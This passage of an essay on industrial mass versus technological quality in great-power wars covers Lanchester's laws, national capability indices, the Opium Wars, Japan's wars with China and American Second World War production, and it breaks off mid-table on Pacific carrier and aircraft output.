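# Industrial mass versus technological quality in great-power contests, and what the record implies for an AI race

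## What mass and quality mean, and how they are measured

The coalition that produced more weapons won the Second World War. In the later decades of the Cold War, the Soviet Union made more steel and tanks than the United States, but it lost. Historians and strategists still disagree about when quantity decides a contest between great powers and when higher quality in smaller numbers beats it. The question now matters for AI too, because leading in AI might give a country more factories than its rival, or better weapons.

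Mass is the volume of goods, weapons and trained people that a side can produce and replace. So over a two-year war, an army with 5,000 tanks and no tank factory has less mass than an army with 2,000 tanks and a factory that makes 500 a month. Quality is how much one unit, such as a weapon, a soldier or a machine, achieves compared with the rival's unit. So the same 1940 fighter aircraft is excellent against a biplane but nearly useless against a jet.

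People use the word "quality" for at least three different advantages, which causes a good deal of confusion. One is a better weapon, such as a gun that pierces armour from twice the distance. Another is a better-trained force, such as a crew that hits with the same gun on the first shot instead of the fourth. A third is a more productive economy, in which each worker makes twice as many guns in a year. Higher productivity, meaning more output per worker or per unit of input, affects a war most directly by supplying more guns rather than better ones, so an advantage in efficiency can become an advantage in mass. It can also pay for laboratories and longer training, which lead to better weapons or crews.

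Countries turn economic strength into military strength through mobilisation, the shifting of national output and labour from civilian to military use. A country with half its rival's output can match the rival's war effort if it mobilises 60% of its own output and the rival mobilises only 30%. In a war of attrition, the side that can keep replacing its losses wins. This favours mass, but quality also matters because it changes the ratio of losses. A side that loses one tank for every four it destroys can sustain the fight with a quarter of the enemy's tank production.

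### Lanchester's laws

In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) worked out how much better a smaller force must be to make up for its numbers, and military analysts still start from his answer. He began by comparing swords with rifles. With swords, one man fights one man, and a general who brings twice as many soldiers to the field cannot get many more of them into the fighting line. With rifles, everyone in range can shoot at once, so the smaller force comes under heavier fire per man than it can return.

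Call the two forces Blue and Red. Let B and R stand for their numbers, and M and N for the fighting value of one Blue and one Red unit, meaning the effective hits that each scores in a given time. The losses are then:

dB/dt = −N × R

dR/dt = −M × B

Blue loses men at a rate equal to the number of Reds shooting, multiplied by how well each Red shoots. Blue's own number is not part of this calculation, because a rifleman who aims at individual men will find a target whether 500 or 1,000 stand opposite.

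Lanchester counted two forces as equally strong if they shrink in the same proportion as they fight. Blue's proportional loss is NR/B and Red's is MB/R. Setting these equal gives N × R² = M × B². This is the square law, under which a force's fighting strength is the quality of a unit times the square of the number of units. The difference between the two strengths, M × B² − N × R², stays constant during the battle, so it can be used to calculate the number of survivors. In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,000 Blues meet 1,000 equally good Reds, but the Reds arrive in two separate halves. Blue destroys both halves and loses only 293 men.

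A side with 100 units facing 300 is outnumbered three to one. For the two forces to shrink at the same proportional rate, the larger must lose three units for each one the smaller loses. But the smaller side has only a third as many shooters, so each must be nine times (3 × 3) as effective as an enemy shooter. The formula gives the same result, since 100² × 9 and 300² × 1 both equal 90,000.

Lanchester illustrated the square law with a machine-gunner who can do the work of 16 riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 such gunners, rather than the 63 that dividing 1,000 by 16 would suggest. The enemy concentrates on each gunner the fire that four riflemen would have shared, so he lasts a quarter as long and does only four riflemen's work before he falls.

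All this depends on aimed fire. Lanchester noted that when troops shell a ridge or fire volleys at a position without seeing who is there, they cannot concentrate on the gunner, and his worth moves back towards 16 riflemen. A different rule, the linear law, then applies. Each side's losses depend on the two sides' numbers multiplied together (dB/dt = −N × R × B, and likewise for Red), because a shell hits more people in a crowded wood than in an empty one. Extra soldiers bring extra guns but also give the enemy extra targets, and the two effects cancel. The difference between one side's quality times its numbers and the other's stays constant, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out, so a force three times as good can match one three times as large. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand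 fighting and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

The gap between the two laws is wide. If 300 units fight 100 to the finish, the equations give these results:

| Quality of each unit on the smaller side | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the enemy's | Larger side wins with 283 left | Larger side wins with 200 left |
| 3 times as good | Larger side wins with 245 left | Both sides destroyed |
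| 6 times as good | Larger side wins with 173 left | Smaller side wins with 50 left |
| 9 times as good | Both sides destroyed | Smaller side wins with 67 left |

With units six times as good as the enemy's, the smaller side loses its whole force under one law and keeps half of it under the other. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which law real battles follow, and the evidence on that is poor.

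The best-known success for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 36 days in 1945. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel fitted the equations to the daily American casualties and judged by eye that they matched. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the work by computer. The best square-law fit had an R² of 0.994 (R² measures how closely a curve follows the data, and 1 is a perfect match). But the linear law reached 0.903 on the same data, and a range of intermediate equations scored above 0.99. The evidence for the Japanese side is also weak, because the daily Japanese strengths come from the model and not from records.

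Stymfal's fitted values show that a measure of quality derived from casualty lists depends on which equation the analyst chose beforehand. Under the square law, each Japanese defender inflicted losses at about five times the rate of each American. Some 73,000 Americans went into action against 21,500 Japanese, a ratio of 3.4 to one. The square law squares that ratio, so the defenders would have needed an advantage of more than eleven to one to offset the American numbers. Under the linear law, the best fit for the same battle makes American and Japanese soldiers almost exactly equal in quality.

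Lanchester's laws fit larger land battles less well. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily records from Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, and the Ardennes, Germany's last big offensive in the west. It tested the square law, the linear law and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size. None fitted particularly well, and none was consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted the Ardennes, even with air sorties added to the data. When Lucas and John Dinges counted only the forces fighting each day at Kursk, the linear law fitted best, with an R² of 0.62 against 0.29 for the square law.

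One likely reason for the failures is that a unit's quality changes over time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, point to coefficients that changed during the battle of Kursk, perhaps with terrain and tactics. Stymfal found the same at Iwo Jima, where the rate at which each defender inflicted American casualties varied from day to day and drifted downwards. Lanchester put only weapons into his constants and thought training and morale could not be put into an equation. But a coefficient fitted to casualties reflects weapons, training and morale together, along with bunkers and weather.

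The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) is the most critical assessment. The institute, which compiles databases of battles, lists nine tests on ground combat since the 1970s and concludes that none of them established the square law or, really, the linear one. It adds that Lanchester never expected the equations to work on land, which seems at odds with his chapter's repeated discussion of riflemen and machine-gunners. Still, the evidence mostly supports the institute. Simply counting troops is no substitute for the equations, because the institute found in two collections of battles that the ratio of forces was a poor guide to who won.

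The two laws are better treated as bounds than as forecasts. A large battle consists of many smaller fights, some with aimed fire and some without, so a side outnumbered three to one plausibly needs units between three and nine times as effective as its opponent's to fight on even terms. The figure is closer to nine where each side can find and hit individual targets.

### Measuring whole countries

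Lanchester's basic equations describe two forces already in the field, with no reinforcements, so they leave out industrial production. To compare whole countries, analysts usually use national totals. The most familiar is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year. Steel output is an older measure, popular because ships, guns, rails and machine tools all need steel.

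Scholars of war more often use the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. *The Balance of Power and War* remarks that it is hard to find a study of conflict without it. The index's data come from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, an academic data set that covers states from 1816 to 2022. A country's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average of its shares of the world total in six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure.

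Nearly everything in that list is a count of people or tons. A conscript counts as much as a fighter pilot, and a ton of girders as much as a ton of armour plate. Energy is worse, because a factory that burns twice the coal for the same output raises its country's score. Shaw objects in *The Topography of Geopolitics* that both GDP and CINC favour scale over efficiency, and gives two cases. The Soviet Union passed the United States on CINC in the late 1960s and was still ahead when it collapsed. China drew level with the United States in 2004, when few people would have called the two equally powerful.

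The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed an alternative in 2018. What counts, Beckley argued, is net resources: what a state has left for competition after it has paid the costs of production, welfare and internal security. A billion poor farmers may produce a great deal in total and eat most of it. No one publishes accounts of net resources going back two centuries, so Beckley took up a suggestion by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, that a nation's strength might lie in some combination of total and per-head output, and simply multiplied the two:

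Beckley's index = GDP × GDP per head

Two invented countries show how much this can differ from the gross measures. Magna is large and fairly poor. Parva has a quarter of Magna's people and three times its income per head.

| | Magna | Parva |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 400 million | 100 million |
| GDP per head | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| GDP | $4 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Share of world population | 8% | 2% |
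| Share of world urban population | 6% | 3% |
| Share of world iron and steel | 20% | 10% |
| Share of world energy use | 15% | 12% |
| Share of world military personnel | 15% | 5% |
| Share of world military spending | 14% | 16% |
| CINC (average of the six shares) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Beckley's index (quadrillions) | 40 | 90 |

Magna leads by a third on GDP and by more than half on CINC. On Beckley's index Parva is more than twice as strong. (The units of the index mean nothing by themselves; only the ratio between countries does.)

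Since GDP is population times income per head, Beckley's index equals population times the square of income per head. Lanchester's square law squares numbers, while Beckley's index squares income per head, the economic counterpart of quality. Under the square law, a force with a quarter of the enemy's numbers needs units 16 times as good, whereas a country with a quarter of its rival's population needs only twice the income per head to match it on Beckley's index. The formulas are compatible because one concerns which side survives a gunfight and the other which country has the most resources to spare over years of rivalry. But they give opposite answers about whether quantity or quality counts for more, so an intuition drawn from one will be wrong when applied to the other.

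Beckley, who also tested the index against past wars and disputes, called it a primitive proxy. It leaves out mobilisation. By Shaw's calculations, Japan in the 1940s and the Soviet Union after 1945 were far weaker than the United States in net resources, yet both were serious rivals. Japan turned its whole economy over to the war and accepted severe hardship at home, and neither country had to match American strength everywhere at once. Shaw uses these cases to challenge Beckley's conclusion that the United States has no equal in sight. The index put the United States at 4.2 times China's level in 2018, but earlier challengers did a lot of damage from further behind. The historical figures are also shaky, because the series Shaw relies on has gaps for both Russia and China in the earlier periods.

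The other gap is that income per head does not measure what a country's engineers can build. It works as a stand-in because it often goes along with advanced industry, but an oil exporter may have a very high income and buy all its aircraft abroad. An average over the whole population also hides concentrated effort. The Soviet Union had a far lower income per head than the United States in 1957, but it put the first satellite into orbit that year because the state had concentrated scarce talent and money on rockets while much of the countryside stayed poor.

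## China against Britain and Japan, 1839–1945

Britain won the First Opium War (1839–1842) even though China had the larger economy. Britain went to war after Chinese officials seized opium that British merchants had smuggled in from India, and it demanded compensation and wider access to Chinese ports. Beckley, who treats the war as evidence against gross measures of power, puts China's GDP and defence budget at more than twice Britain's, and its army at 800,000 against a British expedition of 7,000. Britain still won almost every engagement. Beckley attributes this to productivity, as each British industrial worker produced 16 to 33 times as much as a Chinese one.

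The headline figures exaggerate China's numerical advantage. The British fleet that reached China in June 1840 carried about 4,000 fighting men, and reinforcements later raised the total to around 12,000 soldiers and seamen, according to the MIT Visualizing Cultures history project. The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, counts nearly 20,000 British troops over the whole war. It also treats the 800,000 Chinese soldiers as a nominal figure. The emperor mobilised only about 100,000 of them, so the odds were closer to five to one than to a hundred to one. He raised them in instalments that often took months to assemble.

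The Chinese could even be outnumbered in single battles. When the British attacked the city of Zhenjiang in July 1842, they brought nearly 7,000 men against a garrison of perhaps 3,000 to 4,000. Lanchester's example of an army that arrives in two halves and loses both applies well here, although the Chinese army arrived in many more parts.

### Ships, steam and the Grand Canal

The gap in weapons was widest at sea. In November 1839 two British frigates with 46 guns between them fought 29 Chinese vessels near Canton (Guangzhou). Sixteen were war junks and 13 were fire boats, filled with straw and brushwood to be set alight and floated into the enemy. At least 15 Chinese died, and one British sailor was wounded. The main fleet of 1840 had 16 warships with 540 guns, plus four armed steamers. Its guns outranged the Chinese coastal batteries, so British ships could shell a fort from a safe distance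 before troops landed to take it. In January 1841 the British captured two forts at Chuanbi in an hour. An estimated 500 or more Chinese were killed, and 38 British were wounded.

Steam extended this advantage from the coast to the rivers. A large sailing warship needs deep water and a favorable wind, and a Chinese river might have neither. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer built for the East India Company, drew only six feet of water fully loaded. It could chase junks into the shallows, land troops, and tow the big sailing ships against wind and tide until their guns were in range. By the end of the war, several other iron steamers had joined it.

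Ships also moved faster than Chinese soldiers could march. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, spread its troops among fortifications along an enormous coast, while the British moved up and down it looking for weak points. From the start, the British had hoped to pressure the court by threatening to cut off northern China from the richer south. In the summer of 1842, their fleet sailed up the Yangtze and took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried southern tax grain to Beijing, so a few thousand men at one junction could threaten the capital's food without first defeating the rest of the Chinese army. Less than six weeks later, the Qing signed a peace treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, an indemnity and access to five ports.

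A report to the British government in 1847 counted 69 British dead and 451 wounded in combat, and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. Other estimates put the Chinese figure under 8,000, which is still about 15 Chinese casualties for every British one.

Disease was much more dangerous to the British than Chinese guns were. Between July and December 1840, their hospitals recorded 448 deaths, more than six times the British combat deaths in the entire war. One regiment from Madras had only 50 of its 560 men fit for duty. Britain could send replacements from India, but a long campaign inland would have been expensive. The Hoover Institution argues that China might have done better by letting the British advance into the interior, beyond the reach of their ships' guns. That may be right, but the Grand Canal was within reach of those guns, so the court would have had to wait out the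 invasion without its southern grain.

The Qing also had little to spare for a foreign war. *China's GDP*, in a critique of historical estimates, cites the historian Albert Feuerwerker's rough calculations that the government's share of output was 4 to 8% in the early Qing period, compared with 13% under the Song dynasty several centuries before. One explanation is that China faced fewer military threats and so kept its government small. The Qing defence budget was twice Britain's, but it had to support 800,000 men, and much of the army served as a scattered police force against bandits and rebels.

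Revolt made this much worse in the Second Opium War of 1856–60. By then the Taiping rebels, whose uprising killed millions, held Nanjing and much of the lower Yangtze. Many of the dynasty's soldiers were fighting in the south when fewer than 20,000 British and French troops captured Beijing in 1860. In Beckley's terms, China had large output but few net resources.

### What China's manufacturing consisted of

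In 1839 China was probably the world's largest manufacturer and largest economy. If so, the Opium Wars look like a victory of technological quality over industrial mass. This reading relies on Paul Bairoch's 1982 estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing back to 1750. The shares below appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, and the figures per head in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*.

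| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, share of world manufacturing (%) | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom, share (%) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Japan, share (%) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| China, output per head (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Britain, output per head | 10 | 16 | 64 | 87 | 100 |

*India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) reproduces an estimate that China had 29.8% of world manufacturing output in 1830, the closest year to the First Opium War for which there is an estimate. By 1913 its share was 3.6%. On Bairoch's numbers, China's own output fell by 39% over those years, and its share fell much further because world output rose about fivefold.

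The per-head figures cast doubt on Beckley's claim about productivity. In 1830 Britain scored 25 and China 6, a ratio of about four to one. The ratio reached 16 to one in 1860 and 33 to one in 1900, so Beckley's "16 to 33 times", which matches those two ratios exactly, seems to describe a period well after the First Opium War. It also seems to measure output per inhabitant rather than output per worker, and output per inhabitant depends partly on how many people work in industry.

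A direct comparison of workers gives a smaller gap, even for a later date. In *Measuring China's performance in the world economy*, Ma, de Jong and Xu (2016) matched products in the two countries' industrial censuses and adjusted for price differences. They found that a Chinese manufacturing worker in 1912 produced about 16% as much as a British one in 1907, a gap of roughly six to one. They add that the true gap may have been smaller, because the Chinese census, unlike the British one, included family workshops. The gap is unlikely to have been 16 to one or more in 1839, before most of Britain's industrial growth.

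Bairoch's shares are partly guesswork. No one counted the output of the millions of Chinese households that spun and wove at home. Bairoch guessed how many manufactured goods people in such a society would have consumed, added later factory production, and subtracted the handmade goods that imports had displaced. Chiffrephilia's *De-industrialisation then and now* (2010), a detailed blog essay, notes that scholars have criticised this method and Bairoch's vague sources, although no one has overturned the estimates. It argues that Bairoch overstated both how much Asia produced before the 1830s and how far its output then fell. For example, Feuerwerker found that Chinese weaving grew slightly between 1870 and 1910, because hand weavers could use cheap imported yarn from mills. These objections are convincing, and the figure of 30% for China in 1830 is probably too high, but it would have to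 be far too high for Britain to have been ahead that year.

In the war, the kind of goods China made mattered more than the quantity. Even in 1912, food processing accounted for more than 80% of the output in Ma and colleagues' Chinese figures, and textiles employed over 30% of the manufacturing workforce. In Britain, more than half of manufacturing output came from engineering and from materials such as metals and chemicals. A country that builds locomotives can convert some of its workshops to build steamers and heavy guns, which households with spinning wheels cannot make, however much cloth they produce.

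China's mass in 1839 therefore consisted of people, farms and handicrafts. Britain had more and better steam engines, modern heavy guns and other goods that decided the naval war. The Opium Wars are good evidence that an industrial country can beat a far larger one that lacks machine industry, but they provide little evidence about whether better weapons can beat a rival that mass-produces slightly worse ones.

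### Japan's naval victory, 1894–95

China's next big defeat is a closer test, because China had by then bought modern weapons. Japan and China went to war in 1894 over control of Korea. By Bairoch's figures, China still manufactured several times as much as Japan. Its northern fleet included two German-built battleships with thicker armour and heavier main guns than most Japanese ships. Japan relied on faster cruisers, many of which carried new quick-firing guns that could shoot several times a minute.

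The fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September 1894. Japanese gunners hit the Chinese battleships repeatedly without sinking them, but China lost five lighter ships and Japan lost none. The surviving Chinese ships took shelter in the port of Weihaiwei, where they surrendered in February 1895 after Japanese troops had captured the forts on land. China's southern fleets, which answered to other regional officials, mostly stayed out of the war, so China never used its full numbers, as in 1840. The peace treaty required China to cede Taiwan and pay an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver, more than twice the government's yearly revenue.

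Domestic factories explain little of this result, since Japan had no great lead in manufacturing. Foreign yards had built most of the best ships on both sides, so Japan's advantage lay in which ships it chose and how well it used them. Historians still argue over how much of the Chinese defeat to blame on older guns and a shortage of good shells, and how much on poor training and command. Either way, quality decided the war, mainly the quality of each side's forces and their organisation.

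### Japan's unfinished war, 1937–45

By the 1930s Japan had a real industrial lead. Ma and colleagues cite 1935 figures in which iron and steel industries made up 37.9% of Japanese manufacturing and only 12.6% of Chinese manufacturing. Harrison (1998) estimates in *The economics of World War II* that China still had 3.1 times the population of Japan and its colonies, 4.9 times the territory and about 1.4 times the GDP. Those ratios imply that the average income in China was less than half that in the Japanese empire. On Beckley's index, Japan was ahead by about 1.6 to one.

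That predicts the start of the war well. Japan invaded in July 1937, and by the end of October 1938 it had taken Shanghai, Nanjing, Wuhan and Guangzhou, along with most of China's modern industry. The Chinese economy disintegrated, as Harrison says the economies of poor countries tend to do under heavy attack. Farmers produce only a small surplus, which they trade to the towns for manufactured goods. When factories switch to making weapons, or fall to the enemy, the towns have less to offer and farmers stop sending food. Poor governments also lack the officials and the transport to manage the shortage.

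But Japan could not finish the war. The Chinese government withdrew to Chongqing, about 1,400 kilometres west of Shanghai, behind mountains and river gorges. Japanese armies depended on railways, rivers and the few good roads, so each advance made supply harder. The Chinese government was also struggling, and its rivalry with the Communists weakened it further. But it still had the territory and people to keep an army in the field, which was enough to avoid defeat.

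Occupation also eroded Japan's advantage, because better troops can win a battle while outnumbered but still need men at every bridge they guard. Japanese troops held the cities and railways, while guerrillas operated in much of the countryside between them. Japan still had about a million soldiers in China in 1945.

Conquest might have been worthwhile for Japan if the captured provinces had paid for their own garrisons. Japanese planners expected to capture rich sources of labour and materials intact, but incomes fell wherever the Axis powers conquered, and extracting anything became harder. Harrison quotes a description of occupied China as "too poor and rebellious to exploit systematically". China's poverty made its economy easy to break, but it also limited what Japan could gain from conquest.

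Japan's aims had grown as well. In 1842 and 1895 the winner wanted territory, money and trading rights, and the court in Beijing could grant these and stay in power. In January 1938 Japan announced that it would no longer deal with Chiang Kai-shek's government and set out to replace it. That required control of the country, or at least a rival Chinese government that people would obey, and Japan achieved neither. The war in China ended only in August 1945, when Japan surrendered after its defeat by the United States.

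## American war production in the Second World War

The Allied victory in the Second World War is the strongest case in modern history for industrial mass. The Axis powers (Germany, Italy and Japan) began with armies that fought better man for man, and many of their weapons were better too. But the Allies made far more of nearly everything, and from 1942 to 1944 the United States made more than half of the Allied total.

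In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the US War Production Board, valued each country's munitions at American prices and concluded that the Allies won in the end through "their ability to produce more, and vastly more, munitions than the Axis". The table shows Goldsmith's estimates, which Harrison (1988) reprints in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, alongside the GDP ratios that Harrison published in 1998. Munitions are in billions of dollars a year at 1944 prices. The first column gives the 1935–39 average for munitions and the 1938 figure for GDP.

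| | Before the war | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Britain and Canada | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Ratio of Allied to Axis GDP | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

In 1940 the United States made a quarter as many munitions as Germany. By 1944 it made almost twice as many as Germany and Japan together.

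The GDP ratios have several limitations. Harrison's text gives 3.3 for 1944, but a later correction to the Soviet figures lowers this to 3.1. Harrison also counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout, although neither was at war with Germany before 1941. Britain and France alone had only 70% of the GDP of the Axis great powers. The ratios also leave out colonies, China and every conquered country except France. When Harrison adds up all the territory each side held in 1942, at 1938 incomes, the Allied lead shrinks to 1.3 to one. That figure overstates Axis strength, because most Axis conquests proved as disappointing as occupied China, so the effective lead was probably closer to two to one.

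Counts of weapons show a larger gap. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, credits the Allies with 370,000 combat aircraft to the Axis's 144,000, and with 216,000 tanks and self-propelled guns to 51,000. The Allied lead in soldiers was much smaller, at 1.4 to one. These totals cover only the months in which each country was at war. They also treat all aircraft or tanks as equal, so an eight-ton Japanese light tank counts as much as a 55-ton German Tiger. Goldsmith's method handles this better because a heavy tank costs more than a light one, but price is still only a rough guide to a weapon's worth in battle.

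The United States was also the richest great power per head. In 1938 its GDP was 4.7 times Japan's and its income per head 2.6 times, a lead of about twelve to one on Beckley's index. Because the United States had both advantages, the Pacific war cannot show whether a large economy beats a productive one. The United States also devoted a smaller share of its income to the war, with military spending peaking at about 42% of national income, compared with 76% in Japan. Applying those shares to each country's 1944 GDP puts the American war effort at roughly $630 billion and the Japanese at $144 billion, in 1990 prices.

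### Conversion and new factories

American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Part of the increase in war production came from using idle people and machines. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, notes that five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941. Total output grew by about half between 1939 and 1944, so consumer spending could rise even while some 40% of output went to the war. Gropman objects to calling any of this a miracle and points to the country's raw materials, its skilled workers and the two oceans that kept bombers away.

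The car industry was the biggest case of conversion. Americans bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941, according to San Jose State University, and only 139 in 1943. Carmakers meanwhile built 2.6 million military trucks and 49,000 tanks, along with 75% of the country's aircraft engines and 47% of its machine guns.

Conversion was harder than it looks from those numbers, because a car plant's tools were designed for making cars. In *CONVERSION for WAR*, Geschelin (1942) compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod, which joins piston to crankshaft, took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for the Cadillac's. The Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces, and the Cadillac's had one. The carmakers' main contribution was knowing how to break such a job into small steps, put a machine or a lightly trained worker at each,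 and keep the parts moving.

Decades of investment had made that possible. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919, according to *Engines of Power* (2021). In a steam-driven factory, managers had to arrange the machines around the shafts and belts that carried power from one big engine. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which an assembly line requires.

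Existing plants were not enough. Spending on factory construction rose from $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942, by Gropman's figures, even though construction diverted steel and labour from current arms production. Whole industries, including synthetic rubber, had to start almost from nothing. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off most of America's natural rubber when the national stockpile covered about a year of ordinary civilian use. Synthetic rubber plants made 234,000 tons in 1943 and over 800,000 in the last year of the war. Without them, the army would have run short of tyres for its 2.6 million trucks.

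Mass production depended on standard designs. American and Soviet factories used single-purpose machines to make a limited range of weapons from interchangeable parts. German industry had long favoured small firms, skilled craftsmen and constant improvement of the product, an approach Harrison blames for high costs and small quantities. When Germany moved to mass production in 1942–43, its output of combat aircraft rose from 11,600 in 1942 to 34,100 in 1944, when American output was more than twice as high.

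### Willow Run

A standard design is a problem when the enemy keeps improving, as Ford discovered at Willow Run, its huge bomber plant near Detroit. *Chronology*, a timeline of the plant and its workers' housing, dates the army's letters of intent for the B-24, a four-engined bomber, to 21 February 1941. Ford broke ground that April and finished its first bomber in September 1942, almost 19 months after the letters. Full output, at one bomber every 63 minutes, came only in March 1944, after about 37 months. (The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum's account of the project, puts the peak in April.)

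The museum blames much of the delay on the government's constant changes to the B-24, each of which meant altering the assembly line. The plant also had difficulty with workers, and housing was so short that in August 1942 the state police evicted bomber workers who were camping nearby. Sherman, writing in a local newspaper, counts 56 bombers in all of 1942, 31 in January 1943 and 190 that June. At its peak the plant made 453 in a month. Its workforce was shrinking as it reached that peak, falling from 42,506 in June 1943 to 28,411 a year later, partly because it passed work to subcontractors.

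Ford planned to raise output to 650 bombers a month. But after September 1944 the government cut its orders sharply because it wanted the newer B-29, which other plants were building, for the war against Japan. Willow Run had taken three years to reach full speed, and it ran at that speed for well under a year before a better aircraft replaced the B-24. It still delivered 8,685 B-24s, including 1,893 kits that other firms assembled, and the United States' greater wealth let it tolerate the delay.

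### Learning curves

Factories also got faster with practice. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a given aeroplane falls as a power of the number the plant has built so far. In terms of labour:

hours for the nth unit = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

Under this rule, every doubling of the number built cuts the labour per unit by the same percentage. The exponent b determines how big the cut is.

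Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that the United States built to outpace German submarines, are the classic example. ATD (2005), an association of workplace trainers, reports that the Calship yard in California spent 1.73 million labour hours on its first Liberty ship and only 406,000 on its fastest, three years later. Suppose the fastest was the yard's 256th. Going from one ship to 256 takes eight doublings, over which labour fell to 23.5% of its starting level. The eighth root of 0.235 is about 0.834, so each doubling cut the labour by nearly 17%, and b is about 0.26. The curve then looks like this:

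| Ship number | Labour hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,730,000 |
| 2 | 1,443,000 |
| 4 | 1,204,000 |
| 16 | 838,000 |
| 64 | 583,000 |
| 256 | 406,000 |

Two-thirds of the reduction in labour came in the first 16 ships. By the end, the labour that went into the first ship was enough to build four. The fastest ship was not typical. In 1943, the average ship took 574,000 labour hours and 85 days to build, and yards delivered 3.4 ships a day (Naval Gazing, 2021).

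Economists disagree about how much of this was learning. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) uses records of the yards' investment and finds that new cranes and machinery explain some of the gains that had been credited to learning. The yards also gained some of their speed by building lower-quality ships. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) covers over 500 military products and attributes about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to improvements that came with time regardless of output. The effect of experience is easier to isolate in wartime, when the army ordered what the fighting required, than in peacetime, when low costs also raise demand. For example, monthly output of a Ford armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped steeply, but the hours per car kept falling, as one would expect if workers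 and managers were learning from each car they built.

American manufacturing as a whole seems to have become less efficient during the war. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* calculates that total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. This could happen despite steep learning curves because many workers had to learn unfamiliar jobs, such as making bomber wings instead of fitting car doors, and shortages and design changes interrupted their work. The extra output thus came mainly from more workers, longer hours and new plant, in an economy that was already highly productive before the war.

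### Why output needed time

Willow Run took 37 months to reach full output, far longer than the six weeks Germany needed to defeat France. Harrison therefore applies the economic explanation of the war only from the end of 1941 or some time in 1942. Before then, he argues, surprise, speed and skill counted for more than production. The larger economies could use their advantage only once the early Axis offensives had failed, which he says happened in Europe at the Battle of Moscow in late 1941.

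Germany had prepared for this kind of short war. Goldsmith estimates that it bought as many munitions between 1935 and 1939 as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. American industrial potential did not help France in 1940, when the United States was spending about 2% of its national income on defence. Industrial potential can also be captured. French industry produced for Germany after the defeat, which is one reason the Allied lead in GDP fell to its lowest point in 1941.

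Harrison thinks that Axis military mistakes, more than economic weakness, ended the run of quick victories. If that is right, American mass won a long war after others had kept the Axis from winning a quick one. Britain stayed in the fight behind the Channel, and the Soviet Union survived the invasion of 1941 mostly with weapons it had made itself. The United States could take its time because two oceans protected it.

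Once the war had become one of attrition, a large margin of output also let a rich coalition survive mistakes, such as a failed landing or a bomber plant that ran a year late. The Axis had no such margin. Its soldiers' skill still made victory harder for the Allies, since British and American troops often lost when they fought them on equal terms. Harrison argues that this is why the western Allies built up an advantage of roughly three to one over the opposing forces before their main offensives.

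### Carriers and aircraft in the Pacific

The Pacific war went through the same two stages. At Midway in June 1942, three American carriers faced four Japanese carriers and sank all four, losing one. Codebreaking, good decisions and luck contributed heavily to the victory, and no American ship begun after Pearl Harbor took part. By the end of the year, the United States had lost four of its seven large carriers, and Japan had lost four of the six that attacked Pearl Harbor.

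Up to this point the carrier war was fairly even, but the two sides differed in their ability to replace losses. The table combines Harrison's aircraft figures with the number of large carriers that entered service each year.

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US combat aircraft | 24,900 | 54,100 | 74,100 | 37,500 |
| Japanese combat aircraft | 6,300 | 13,400 | 21,000 | 8,300 |
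| US large carriers | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Japanese large carriers | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

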